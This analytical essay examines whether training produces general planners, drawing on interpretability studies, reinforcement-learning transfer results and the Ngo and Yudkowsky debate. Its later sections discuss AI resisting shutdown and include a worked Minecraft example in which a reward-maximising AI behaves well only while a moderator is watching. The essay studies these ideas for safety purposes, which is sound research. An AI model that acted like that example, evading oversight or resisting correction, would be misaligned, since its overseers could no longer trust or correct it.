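The timing of human evolution offers some evidence about such a step. Robin Hanson imagined people trying to open five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Each person has one hour to open all five in turn, and only the successes get reported. In those reports, the three hardest locks each take about a quarter of an hour, because anyone who took much longer ran out of time. The same would be true of a lock that normally takes a million years.

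The times therefore don't show how hard each lock was, but they do limit how many hard locks there were. Someone who had to open many hard locks in an hour would probably finish just before the end. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. If human evolution needed *n* hard steps, the share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth is about

(4.5 / 5.6)<sup>*n*</sup>.

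For seven steps this probability is about a fifth, but for fifty it is less than one in 50,000. So human ancestors probably didn't get past dozens of hard steps by luck. Several hard steps are also very unlikely to fall within the six million years since humans and chimpanzees separated. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that this period contains at most one. That still weakens the argument about AI, because one hard step is enough to separate a clever ape from a general planner.

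Brandon Carter, the physicist who introduced this model in 1983, was more pessimistic. He thought that if intelligence usually evolved quickly, it should have appeared much earlier in Earth's history. Its late arrival suggested to him that it normally takes far longer than a planet stays habitable. Mills and colleagues suggest instead that human ancestors had to wait for the environment to change, for instance for enough oxygen to build up. They don't claim to have disproved Carter's model. But if they are right, the delay is weak evidence of how hard intelligence was to evolve, and the formula isn't reliable either, because it assumes that each step has a constant chance of happening once the previous one is complete.

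### Exploding cars

Quintin Pope attributes the sudden growth in human abilities to culture. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he argues more generally that if people understand the mechanism behind that growth, and the mechanism doesn't apply to AI, they shouldn't cite human evolution when forecasting how fast AI will develop, even as an illustration.

His example is a company called EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode. Other carmakers worry that theirs might explode too, until they find out that "insane space clowns" run EVO-Inc. and use armed landmines as hubcaps. The other carmakers don't do this, so they can learn almost nothing about their own cars from the explosions. If they drew safety lessons from EVO-Inc. anyway, they might put armour between the driver and the wheels, which wouldn't stop a fuel tank from catching fire.

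Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, disagreed in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He wrote that Pope's standard would rule out most reference-class arguments, which predict the outcome of one case from similar cases, because the mechanisms nearly always differ in some way. He also thought people should learn something from EVO-Inc. A major carmaker that really used landmines as hubcaps and still dominated the market would be a reason to doubt that companies notice obvious dangers.

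Mowshowitz then argued that people would surely worry less about AI if civilization had developed gradually over millions of years and humans consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness. He concluded that what actually happened must be a reason to worry more. This follows from the rules of probability. If not seeing something would lower a person's confidence in a hypothesis, seeing it must raise that confidence at least slightly.

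Pope replied that his rule was ordinary probability too. The prediction he was disputing assumes that some general feature of optimization caused the human jump and will cause another in AI. But Pope thought culture made the human jump almost certain whether or not such a feature exists. The probability of the jump is then close to 1 either way, as it is under the selection effect, so the human case isn't evidence for or against such a feature. He didn't think Mowshowitz's alternative history was a useful comparison because he considered it nearly impossible.

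Pope also denied that his standard was unusual, since most facts are not evidence about most other facts. The dust on his pillow, for instance, is not evidence about North Korea's nuclear weapons. That comparison is unfair to Mowshowitz, because natural selection and AI training both improve performance without foresight, while dust and weapons have nothing relevant in common. Pope accepted that evolution and AI development share some causes but argued that these causes play different roles in each.

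Mowshowitz later accepted that he had read the rule more broadly than Pope intended. He also agreed that if certain mechanisms made the human jump inevitable, people should discuss those mechanisms instead of citing the jump. He still thought the example was useful, because most people wouldn't find the mechanisms obvious without it.

Pope's rule is reasonable, but it weakens the argument about sudden jumps more than the argument about planning. Jan Kulveit objected that nobody understands the human jump well enough to meet the rule's first condition. For planning, the second condition is also in doubt, because planning is efficient when problems keep changing, and that could matter as much for a neural network as for an ape. EVO-Inc.'s cars presumably had wheels as well as landmines. Other carmakers should expect to use wheels too, because rolling takes less energy than dragging, and they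 could work that out without knowing about EVO-Inc.

The human case shows that a general planner can arise without a designer who intends to make one. It can't show how often training will produce one, so most of the support for the prediction has to come from the mechanism and experiments on machines. Those experiments avoid the selection effect, because a researcher who trains a hundred networks also sees the ones that don't learn to plan.

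## Whether trained networks plan beyond their training tasks

To support the conclusion that training for competence produces general planners, researchers would need to show that networks learn to plan without having planning built in, and that this planning works on tasks outside their training. A network that learned to plan only on its training tasks would be like a rat, which plans but couldn't learn chemistry. If a network handled new tasks without planning, its success might simply come from knowing a great deal.

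### Looking ahead in chess

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally searches through future moves, guided by a neural network that suggests which ones to consider. The network plays well even without the search, reaching a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess when it processes each position only once before picking a move. It might do this by recognizing patterns, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, or by working out what will happen later in the game.

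In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested this on puzzles that recognizing patterns was unlikely to be enough to solve. They started with 900,000 puzzles and discarded those that a smaller, weaker version of the network could solve and those that the full network got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of the remaining puzzles, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate. Giving up the knight makes sense only to a player who foresees the rook's move.

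The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates the lists in 15 layers. Jenner and colleagues ran it on each puzzle and on an altered copy, in which a small change, such as an extra piece, made a different move best. They copied the numbers for a single square from the altered run into the original run. This technique, *activation patching*, shows whether the network relies on the information stored at that square. On average, patching the square where the player's second move would land had the same effect as cutting the probability of the right first move from 50 percent to 13 percent. Patching the most important of the other 61 squares, which exclude the altered square and the square where the first move lands, would have cut it only to about 37 percent.

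They also trained a *probe*, a small program that predicts a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. It predicted the player's second move with 92 percent accuracy. A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the patching result is more important. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines of play, though this depends heavily on the position.

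However, the network learned by imitating a program that people had designed to look ahead, although nobody designed the network itself to do so. For each position, its training target was how often Leela's built-in search had visited each move, as Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*.

Sandmann and colleagues also found that the network sometimes drops a correct move before its final output. They calculated which move it would have chosen after each layer and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right move but the final output didn't. The right move was usually a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced it with a quieter one. In 97 percent of these puzzles, the network's estimate of the chance of winning was higher for the move it had dropped. When the researchers weakened its tendency toward safe play, it solved 72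 percent of them. Rats can also follow a habit even when they know everything they need for a plan.

None of this ability can leave chess, because the network can receive only chess positions and produce only chess moves.

### A planner for pushing boxes

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless early move can trap one in a corner and make the level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game by trial and error over 250 million steps. The network had no human games to copy, no search program and no built-in model of what its moves would do.

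Bush and colleagues guessed that if the network planned, it would do so square by square. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Probes given the network's internal numbers did far better than probes given only the board, so the information wasn't simply visible in the layout. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels the network started with a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

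To test whether the arrows were the network's plan, the researchers changed them in levels designed with a short route and a long one. They added the pattern of numbers that meant "the player will never step here" to the squares on the short route, and added another pattern that pointed toward the long route. When they did this in the network's third layer, the player took the long route and solved the level in 99 percent of attempts, compared with 28 percent when they added random patterns. Making the network push a box the long way was harder; this worked in 81 percent of attempts in the third layer and 56 percent in the first.

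When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the network used the extra time to improve its plans. During training, it began to benefit from such pauses at about the same time as the plans appeared inside it.

This is better evidence for the argument's third premise than the chess network. A process without foresight produced a planner from reward alone, using varied puzzles that penalized short-sighted moves. The evidence is weakest for the claim that the network compares outcomes, because it consists of examples in which a better plan replaced a bad one. The network's design may also have helped, since it arranges its numbers like the grid and repeats its calculation three times before each move. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still an open question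 whether "a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment".

The Sokoban network could plan somewhat beyond its training. It made sensible plans in levels with extra boxes and in levels where walls appeared or disappeared partway through. But these were still Sokoban levels, and the Pac-Man player was a different network, trained separately on Pac-Man.

*Gym-V* (2026), which presents a set of visual tasks for training AI systems, reports that training on a game that takes many turns improved performance mostly on that game. Several kinds of training did help with FrozenLake, in which the player crosses a grid of ice without falling into a hole. But training on FrozenLake made performance worse on 2048, a game about merging numbered tiles. The paper suggests that training can teach a default strategy that is wrong for other games. On tasks that take a single turn, broad training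 transferred to other categories, while narrow training hurt performance. These results fit the third premise's emphasis on variety, but they count against the idea that training on one hard game would be enough to produce general planning.

### What an agent with many goals must know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) assumed that an agent can already reach many different goals and proved that its choices must then contain a world model.

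Their theorem applies to an environment that has a finite number of states and whose rules never change. The agent can see the whole state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. Each goal it receives consists of up to *n* steps in order, possibly with alternatives, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

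Let *P* be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular result. Anyone who can find out what the agent would do for different goals can then calculate *P* with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose a lever opens a door half the time, and the agent does at least 90 percent as well as the best possible agent. The error is at most 0.24 if the agent can handle goals with 11 steps, and at most 0.07 if it can handle goals with 101 steps.

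The proof extracts this information from the agent's choices. Suppose the agent is told to aim either for the door to open at most 40 times in 100 presses or for it to open more than 40 times, and to signal its choice with its first action. A competent agent picks the more likely result. Replacing 40 with other numbers until the choice flips reveals roughly how often the lever opens the door. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate results needs no such model, because its choices need not reveal anything about *P*.

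The proof uses only a small set of simple goals, so an agent that does well on them must know enough, in principle, to reach any other goal in the same environment. This is the closest mathematical result to the claim that narrow training produces general ability. Richens and colleagues suggest that the result could replace theories that explain animals' mental abilities by scarce food or complicated social life. An animal that had to get simple either-or choices right the first time, because a mistake could kill it, would need a world model even without those pressures.

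The words "in the same environment" limit what this means for machines. A network that could reach every possible goal in Sokoban would have to contain a model of Sokoban, but it wouldn't need any information about the building where its computer stands. Human ancestors, by contrast, became able to act in environments that were new to all of them. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a new environment requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in a familiar one.

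The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. Alice's complete list of 380 routes contains enough information to draw Beth's map, because the route between any two neighbouring places is a single road. But Alice only follows routes she has memorized, and the theorem would still imply that she has a world model as long as she could get everywhere.

Under the formula, an agent can also be ignorant of rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.001, the agent with 101-step goals may be wrong about that probability by almost 0.005, nearly five times its true value. A machine could therefore be very competent and still know almost nothing about a rare event, such as its operators switching it off.

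In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or can't see everything. So the theorem probably doesn't depend on its most idealized assumptions. But it still assumes that the agent can reach many goals, which is what the argument from human evolution is meant to predict.

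### Rhymes chosen in advance

A language model writes one token at a time, but it may still prepare for later ones. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), the researchers found an internal representation of "rabbit" that produced the rhyme and shaped the words leading up to it. When they changed this representation, the model wrote a different ending and a line that fit it.

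Hanna and Ameisen turned this into a definition. A model plans a word if an internal representation of that word causes the model both to write it later and to choose earlier words that fit it. For example, if a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" writes "an" because it is going to write "accountant", it is planning, though only one word ahead.

The researchers tested Qwen-3 models, open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters. The smallest models always wrote "a". The largest model usually wrote "an" where it belonged, but did so less reliably when the researchers removed its representation of the coming noun. Multiplying that representation by five made some mid-sized models write "an" more often too. On rhyming couplets, however, the models rarely planned far ahead. They often represented a rhyming word early,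 but even the large ones didn't build the rest of the line around it.

Results for other open models are mixed. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used probes on three families of models and could often read the coming rhyme at the line break, before the model had written the second line. They then replaced the model's internal state at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. Google's Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63 percent of attempts. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 hardly ever did, because they took the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line. The probes had worked on these two models as well, so probes alone would not have revealed the difference.

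*What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive and reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models, including small ones. Both results can be right, because a model that keeps going back to the first line for its rhyme may still choose words that lead up to a particular ending.

Nobody built these abilities in. They seem to grow with model size, so the leading models, which are much larger than most of those in the experiments, may plan further ahead. But the plans cover only a few words, and poems are common in the models' training text. The experiments are therefore evidence that training on prediction can produce a little planning, but they don't test whether that planning extends to new kinds of tasks.

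### From mathematics to other subjects

Reinforcement learning on mathematics comes closer to the training the argument describes. A model tries to solve problems, and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. If training on hard problems produces a general planner, a model trained this way should also improve at programming, science and practical planning.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 existing models and found that most of those that were good at mathematics had not improved correspondingly in other areas. They then ran a controlled experiment in which they trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model using only mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, and the other by *fine-tuning*, in which it imitated solutions written by a stronger model. The table gives the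 copies' scores in percent.

| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Recognizing made-up content (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

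Reinforcement learning improved every score, including those for subjects far from mathematics. Fine-tuning improved mathematics almost as much but damaged several other abilities. Reinforcement learning also raised the planning score sixfold without any training on planning, which seems to be the most direct support for the argument. Fine-tuning raised that score slightly more, so the improvement doesn't depend on learning from reward. The starting score was also so low that part of the gain may have come from learning to work through a question and answer in the expected form.

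The result also depends on the model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model by reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems from the same project. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but didn't help on every task.

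Cheng and colleagues explain this by dividing problem-solving into two steps, picking a strategy and carrying it out. In their mathematical model, reward removes strategies that don't work on the training problems and leaves the proportions among the others unchanged. Suppose a model uses strategy A 50 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 20 percent, and only B and C work on the training problems. After long training, it uses B 60 percent of the time and C 40 percent. Suppose it then treats a new problem as similar to the training problems. If only B works on the new problem, the model's chance of picking the right strategy has doubled. If only A works, that chance has fallen from 50 percent to zero. The model has learned no new strategy in either case.

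Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after training. They collected 16 solutions per question each time and grouped them by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7 percent of the trained model's solutions used a strategy missing from the 16 earlier solutions to the same question. Some of these strategies could be new, but 16 solutions are a small sample. A strategy the original model used 5 percent of the time would be missing from all 16 in 44 percent of cases.

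Allowing many more attempts gives a better idea of what a model could already do before training. On most mathematics tests, the trained Qwen model did better with one attempt per problem, but the original solved more problems with 1,024 attempts at each. Training had made good solutions more common but some rare ones even rarer. On a puzzle called BoxNet, however, training only on mathematics problems raised the success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024. Since the puzzle isn't mathematical, the training had transferred to a different kind of problem.

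Other experiments point in both directions:

- *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates guaranteed minimum levels of performance and finds that mathematics transfers better than any other subject. It improved the guarantee for every other subject, by as much as 25.9 points for general reasoning. Training on SQL, a language for querying databases, made the guarantee for mathematics worse.
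- *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work showing that reinforcement learning on mathematics alone is not enough for general reasoning.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with the argument. It compares training on mathematics with training on ordinary chat, in which a second model scored the answers. The chat training improved performance on mathematics and programming almost as much as the mathematics training did. Much of the improvement therefore probably doesn't come from learning to solve hard mathematical problems. The training seems instead to bring out abilities that the model already had.

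This evidence makes it unlikely that a modest amount of mathematics training produces one general planner. If it did, both Gemma and Qwen should improve wherever planning helps. But the experiments can't rule out that much longer training would produce one. Cheng and colleagues trained models with 12 billion and 14 billion parameters for 200 steps, a tiny run by the standards of leading companies.

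### How long a task can be

Another way to look for generality is to compare the best models' performance across many subjects. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model has a *time horizon* of two hours if it has a 50 percent chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model is often much faster.

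METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared nine sets of tasks. In programming, mathematics contests and science questions, time horizons ranged from 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. On tasks that required models to use a computer through its screen or web pages, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. At a doubling every four months, a horizon fifty times shorter would take nearly two years to reach the current level of the others. Tesla's self-driving system improved more slowly, doubling its horizon about every 20 months.

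This pattern could reflect uneven progress by a fairly general system. A system can plan the right next step and still fail because it can't click the right button. OSWorld, which introduced one of the computer-use tests, attributes 75 percent of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But the pattern could also reflect separate progress on separate skills. Developers deliberately train models on programming and mathematics, so long horizons in both don't show that either skill came from the other.

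The figures are also rough. METR had to estimate how long many of the tasks take people, and it expects real work to be harder for AI than tests with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's newer page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, mainly covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR warns there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, and the best models had reached that limit by May 2026. It still describes AI abilities as "jagged" and expects time horizons for economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

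### The problem of pretraining

Nearly every language model in these experiments was trained on a huge amount of human text before it began reinforcement learning. That text includes recipes, battle plans, business proposals and detective stories. To predict the next line of a plan, a model has to represent what the planner wants and what would achieve it. A model that plans after pretraining may therefore have copied the skill from people.

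If language models plan because gradient descent copied the planning that natural selection produced in humans, they are not an independent second case of a blind process producing planning. This matters more for the argument from human evolution than for safety, since a machine can use a skill however it acquired it.

Pretraining also makes the later training look narrower than it is. Huan and colleagues used only mathematics problems, but their model had already learned about programming, medicine and everyday life. It is more like a widely read adult who finds that a logic course helps at work than an ape that learned to chip handaxes and then designed a rocket. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning environments, similarly describes such training as mainly bringing out knowledge that is already present. It reports that training on other subjects helps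 very little in areas such as abstract logic, which are rarer in the pretraining text.

A cleaner experiment would start with networks that had never seen human text. Researchers could express several kinds of problem in one format, so that a network trained on one kind could take the others as input. A grid might represent a warehouse full of boxes, a road map or a timetable. One group of networks would train on difficult box puzzles that never repeated. A second would train for the same length of time on a few puzzles that it could memorize, and a third would get no training. All three would then learn to arrange timetables from a small number of examples.

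If the argument is right, the first group should learn timetables much faster than the second. Researchers could use probes and interventions to check whether the first group reused the machinery it had used to plan the box puzzles. They could also change what counted as a good timetable without giving any new reward, much as the devaluation test changes how much a rat wants its food. They would need to train many networks from different random starting points and report the ones that learned nothing useful. If the first group had no advantage, that would be good evidence that hard training can produce planners that stay narrow.

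Bush and colleagues have carried out something like the first stage, since their network learned to plan without human text. The second stage is harder to design. A timetable on a grid resembles a Sokoban level much more than a Moon landing resembles a handaxe, so even a clear success would show much less generalization than humans have shown. Removing every plan from a language model's pretraining text would avoid the artificial grids, but it would be difficult because almost any story about people includes someone trying to get what they want.

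### The predictions of 2021

In their 2021 dialogue, Ngo and Yudkowsky made predictions that later progress in AI can partly test. Ngo predicted that a theorem prover could far surpass humans without having real-world goals, but said he would have been "significantly less optimistic" if language models had needed reinforcement learning in complex environments before they could learn to reason.

Yudkowsky suspected that "Stack More Layers", or building ever larger versions of GPT-3 without changing the method, would not be enough for true general intelligence. He thought GPT-3's training didn't reach sufficiently deep ways of solving problems. He also thought a fairly shallow system might be able to prove the ABC conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. Such a system would memorize an enormous number of proof patterns through self-play and combine them by very deep search, without understanding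 mathematics as people do.

AI systems' success on open problems in mathematics would have surprised many people in 2021, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, because both men had allowed for that possibility. A proof doesn't show whether the system that found it had goals outside mathematics, or whether the system relied on deep understanding or many shallow patterns.

Ngo's prediction was about a system trained only on theorems. A language model pretrained on human text has also learned about companies, governments and computers. If such a model had goals about the real world, they might come from the text or from training on other tasks, so Ngo could still be right. If it had no such goals, Yudkowsky could reply that it had not yet reached the depth he was worried about. He told Ngo that a system trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably be safe at the level of a "village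 idiot", but that he was more concerned about the level of Einstein.

Ngo's condition has only partly held. Language models could do some reasoning before anyone trained them in complex environments, as he had noted about GPT-3. But reinforcement learning then made them much better at it. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* describes a shift toward training them to act in software over many steps. This training gives a model practice at pursuing an outcome despite obstacles, which predicting text alone does not.

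Yudkowsky's doubt about scale looks reasonable in hindsight. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning raised a model's score in competition mathematics from 13 to 56 percent without adding any layers. But nobody knows how capable models would have become through size alone, because developers adopted reinforcement learning as well. The improvement also depended on pretraining, which was GPT-3's method. Yudkowsky further claims that the missing ingredient is a deep way of solving problems that would carry over to everything else. This claim has much less support, because the same mathematics training that helped Qwen with other tasks often made Gemma worse at them.

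A fair test of Ngo's prediction would need a theorem prover that became superhuman by training only on formal statements. Researchers could then search it for any representation of the people who run it. They would probably find none, since its training would have included no information about those people.

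## Whether planning or inherited drives make humans resist correction

In March 1944, 76 Allied airmen escaped from a German prison camp through a tunnel that had taken about a year to dig. A fox in a trap also resists captivity, but by pulling and biting, which takes no planning. Humans can plan their way around obstacles and also have an animal's urge to fight restraint, so their resistance to control doesn't show which of the two is responsible. This matters for AI because a machine might be able to plan without having that urge.

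### Taking over the tribe

In the 2021 dialogue, Ngo said humans want to take over the world mainly because they evolved to do very similar things, such as taking over their tribe. He didn't think this desire followed from a deep fact about intelligence. If he is right, an AI whose training never resembled tribal competition should have little interest in power. Ngo expected that people could question such a system fairly safely, even if it were noticeably more intelligent than they are.

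Yudkowsky and Ngo agreed that this resemblance wasn't the only reason. Yudkowsky added that eliminating five reasons why something would go wrong doesn't help much if two harder ones remain. One that would remain is that a planner usually achieves less of its goal if someone switches it off, whatever its ancestors did.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who was following the discussion, suggested that differences between men and women might be evidence. If men seek power more than equally intelligent women do, something other than intelligence must be driving them. Yudkowsky replied that men may seek power for reasons unrelated to intelligence, but that men and women who are smart enough follow the same reasoning. Neither offered data. Even a large difference would show only that drives add to human ambition, and would not rule out ambition in a planner that lacked those drives.

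A rare medical case comes closer to separating planning from drives. In 2011 Justin Feinstein and colleagues described S.M., a woman who had lost both amygdalae, brain structures important for fear. Her intelligence was normal, but snakes, spiders and horror films didn't frighten her. The day after a man held a knife to her throat in a park, she walked past it again. Her case suggests that people rely heavily on fear to protect themselves and that an ordinary ability to plan doesn't fully replace it. This supports Ngo, although S.M. is a single patient and the amygdala does more than produce fear.

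The two explanations predict different behavior when resistance stops being useful. Suppose a machine's only goal is for someone to prove a list of theorems, and its operators want to replace it with a machine that will finish the list sooner. If planning is the only source of its resistance, it should step aside, because the replacement serves its goal. A machine with something like a survival instinct would resist anyway. The devaluation test used the same logic to show whether rats were pressing a lever for the food or out of habit.

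Language models are an awkward test of Ngo's claim. They never competed in a tribe, but they learned from text written by people whose ancestors did. That text includes many stories about robots that fight to stay switched on, and a model could copy this behaviour without working out a reason for it. Evidence that a language model resists shutdown would not by itself show that Yudkowsky is right about planning.

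### Soares on long tasks and wanting

By 2023 some people were asking when those who had predicted goal-directed AI would admit that language models didn't seem to want anything. Soares answered that this was more or less the same fact as the models being bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects.

He used "want" to mean only that an AI reliably brings about an outcome despite obstacles. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but people might reasonably say it had a goal if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

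Soares argues that long tasks are full of surprises. When someone builds a bridge, the steel may arrive late, the river may flood or a supplier may go bankrupt. The branches of a complete plan would multiply like the entries in Yudkowsky's rulebook, so the builder has to keep replanning. A builder who took up a different project after every setback would rarely finish a bridge. Success therefore requires something that keeps returning to the same target, which is what Soares means by wanting. He finds it unsurprising that natural selection gave humans lasting desires, which they kept pursuing even after hunting a prey animal to extinction.

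Soares added that an AI would not necessarily want what its trainers were aiming for. Human ancestors wanted good meals, warm nights and the admiration of their friends, and together these wants led to offspring. An AI trained to build bridges might similarly end up pursuing the approval of inspectors. He argued that a system that is very good at getting around obstacles would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

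### Replies to Soares

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected that a system can be good at answering "Which action would produce the most X?" without pursuing X. It would give equally good advice about Y if asked, so people could control what it pursued by changing its instructions. The usual arguments about danger assume that an AI has goals people can't control or test. Christiano thought Soares's argument was persuasive because it used "want" both for such goals and for skill at finding actions that produce a given result.

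A defender of Soares replied that Soares's thesis requires an AI to want something, but not necessarily the outcome it describes how to achieve. A person can describe how to destroy the world without wanting to, but they have some other reason for answering, such as winning an argument. The defender thought that an AI able to answer hard and varied enough questions would probably also have goals of its own. But its success at answering wouldn't establish this, because a network could use planning as a subroutine, much as a calculator uses addition, without directing all its behaviour toward one goal.

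Another reply focused on the program around the model. If a program repeatedly prompts a model for the next step toward a target, carries out that step and reports the result, the combined system can be very persistent even if the model has no goals. The system's owner can still change the target, unless one of the steps prevents that.

The readers also disagreed about whether chess programs want anything. Soares thought they show a limited kind of wanting, since they steer toward checkmate however the opponent plays. A critic pointed out that a chess program does nothing if someone flips over the board, so it can plan well without wanting anything in the sense that matters for safety. Both descriptions are accurate, because the program is very persistent against obstacles on the board but can't represent any others.

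A different objection came from a reader who observed that people take up and drop many personal goals, such as going outdoors every day, without trying to protect them. The reader compared this to closing a pie business when pies stop making money. Someone answered that people run pie businesses to serve more lasting goals, such as supporting a family. The first reader agreed, but suspected that flexible wants might be more basic than fixed goals and more likely to appear in AI. An AI with such wants might give up a goal easily.

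A sceptic asked Soares for predictions and offered some, including a 70 percent chance that by December 2025, AI could write novels that judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookstore. If AI could do this, the sceptic was 85 percent confident that an AI about as tool-like as GPT-4 could. Others replied that nobody knows how to measure "tool-like", which is a serious problem for both Soares and his critics. If wanting means reliably overcoming obstacles, then success on long tasks requires wanting almost by definition. But this definition doesn't settle whether the AI would treat its own operators as obstacles.

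### An AI that plays Minecraft

In his conversation with Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander asked about a hypothetical AI trained in the video game Minecraft and rewarded for accomplishments such as finding diamonds or killing a dragon. It might single-mindedly pursue the next accomplishment, or it might develop separate drives for useful things such as food and good tools, as humans did.

Yudkowsky, who had never played Minecraft, said the answer depended on whether the AI was general. For a specialized AI, he imagined something like AlphaGo, in which one network evaluates situations, another suggests actions, and a search written by programmers looks ahead. The game would reward each accomplishment only once, so the AI would learn to do many different things.

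Suppose the AI's judging network overvalued food. The AI would then waste time stockpiling food and earn less reward, so training would correct the error. Yudkowsky expected nearly all such distortions to disappear as long as the game stayed the same after training, though an observer much smarter than humans would still notice strange mistakes. He considered programs like AlphaGo more goal-directed than humans usually are, because they rely so heavily on search, and GPT-2, a language model from 2019, much less goal-directed.

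This case partly supports Ngo. Yudkowsky was describing a strong planner that no one would expect to resist shutdown, because its plans cover nothing outside the game. He even thought developers might be able to safely train an AI of human-level generality in Minecraft if the game stayed the same, the AI could not harm its operators or the system around it, the reward covered everything the operators wanted, and the AI could not become more intelligent than a human. In his view, AI safety is difficult because the most important tasks don't meet these conditions.

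A small change to the example shows how resistance could begin. Suppose the AI plays with people, one of whom is a moderator who bans players for tearing down other players' houses. The wood from a house is worth 5 points, and the AI loses 200 points of future reward if it is banned. If the moderator catches 10 percent of offenders while online, tearing down a house loses 15 points on average. If the chance of being caught falls to 1 percent when the moderator is offline, tearing one down gains 3 points on average. The AI that earns the most reward will behave well only while the moderator is online. It can learn this without a history of tribal competition, as long as its model of the game includes the moderator.

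### Why people accept correction

Alexander had opened the conversation with a human version of the same problem. When parents punish a child for stealing, the child could learn either not to steal or not to get caught. Most children develop at least some real aversion to stealing, and Alexander asked why an AI wouldn't.

Yudkowsky compared children to an animal that grows thicker fur in cold weather. Cold air contains no instructions for making fur, and the animal needs more inherited machinery to respond to the cold than it would need to grow thick fur all year. Similarly, punishment helps give children morals because they are born with the parts needed to build them, and the same treatment may not have that effect on an AI.

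If Yudkowsky is right, Ngo's explanation is less reassuring than it sounds. Natural selection gave humans a drive to seek power, but also tendencies to obey, feel guilty and learn from others. A machine without human ancestors might have none of these.

The tendency to obey can be strong. In Stanley Milgram's first published experiment, in 1963, 26 of 40 men gave a stranger apparent electric shocks of up to 450 volts because an experimenter told them to go on. Some of the volunteers may have suspected the shocks were fake. But people also follow many rules when nobody is watching, and the toddlers in Herrmann and colleagues' tests copied demonstrated solutions far more often than apes did.

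In 1990 Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, proposed an evolutionary explanation for *docility*, by which he meant a tendency to accept what other people teach and recommend. Docile people benefit by learning skills they could never have worked out alone. But they can't check everything they learn, so they also accept some instructions that help the group and harm them, such as fighting in its wars. Docility still spreads as long as its benefits add more to a person's average number of surviving children than the harmful instructions subtract.

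People who followed only the useful instructions would do better still, but Simon argued that human reasoning is too limited to tell which ones those are. Burke and Wills, for example, misjudged the traditional instructions for nardoo. This implies that docility becomes less useful as a planner gets better at judging instructions for itself. An AI that understood the world better than its operators would be in that position. However, its developers could reward obedience directly, so its docility wouldn't have to benefit the AI as human docility had to benefit humans.

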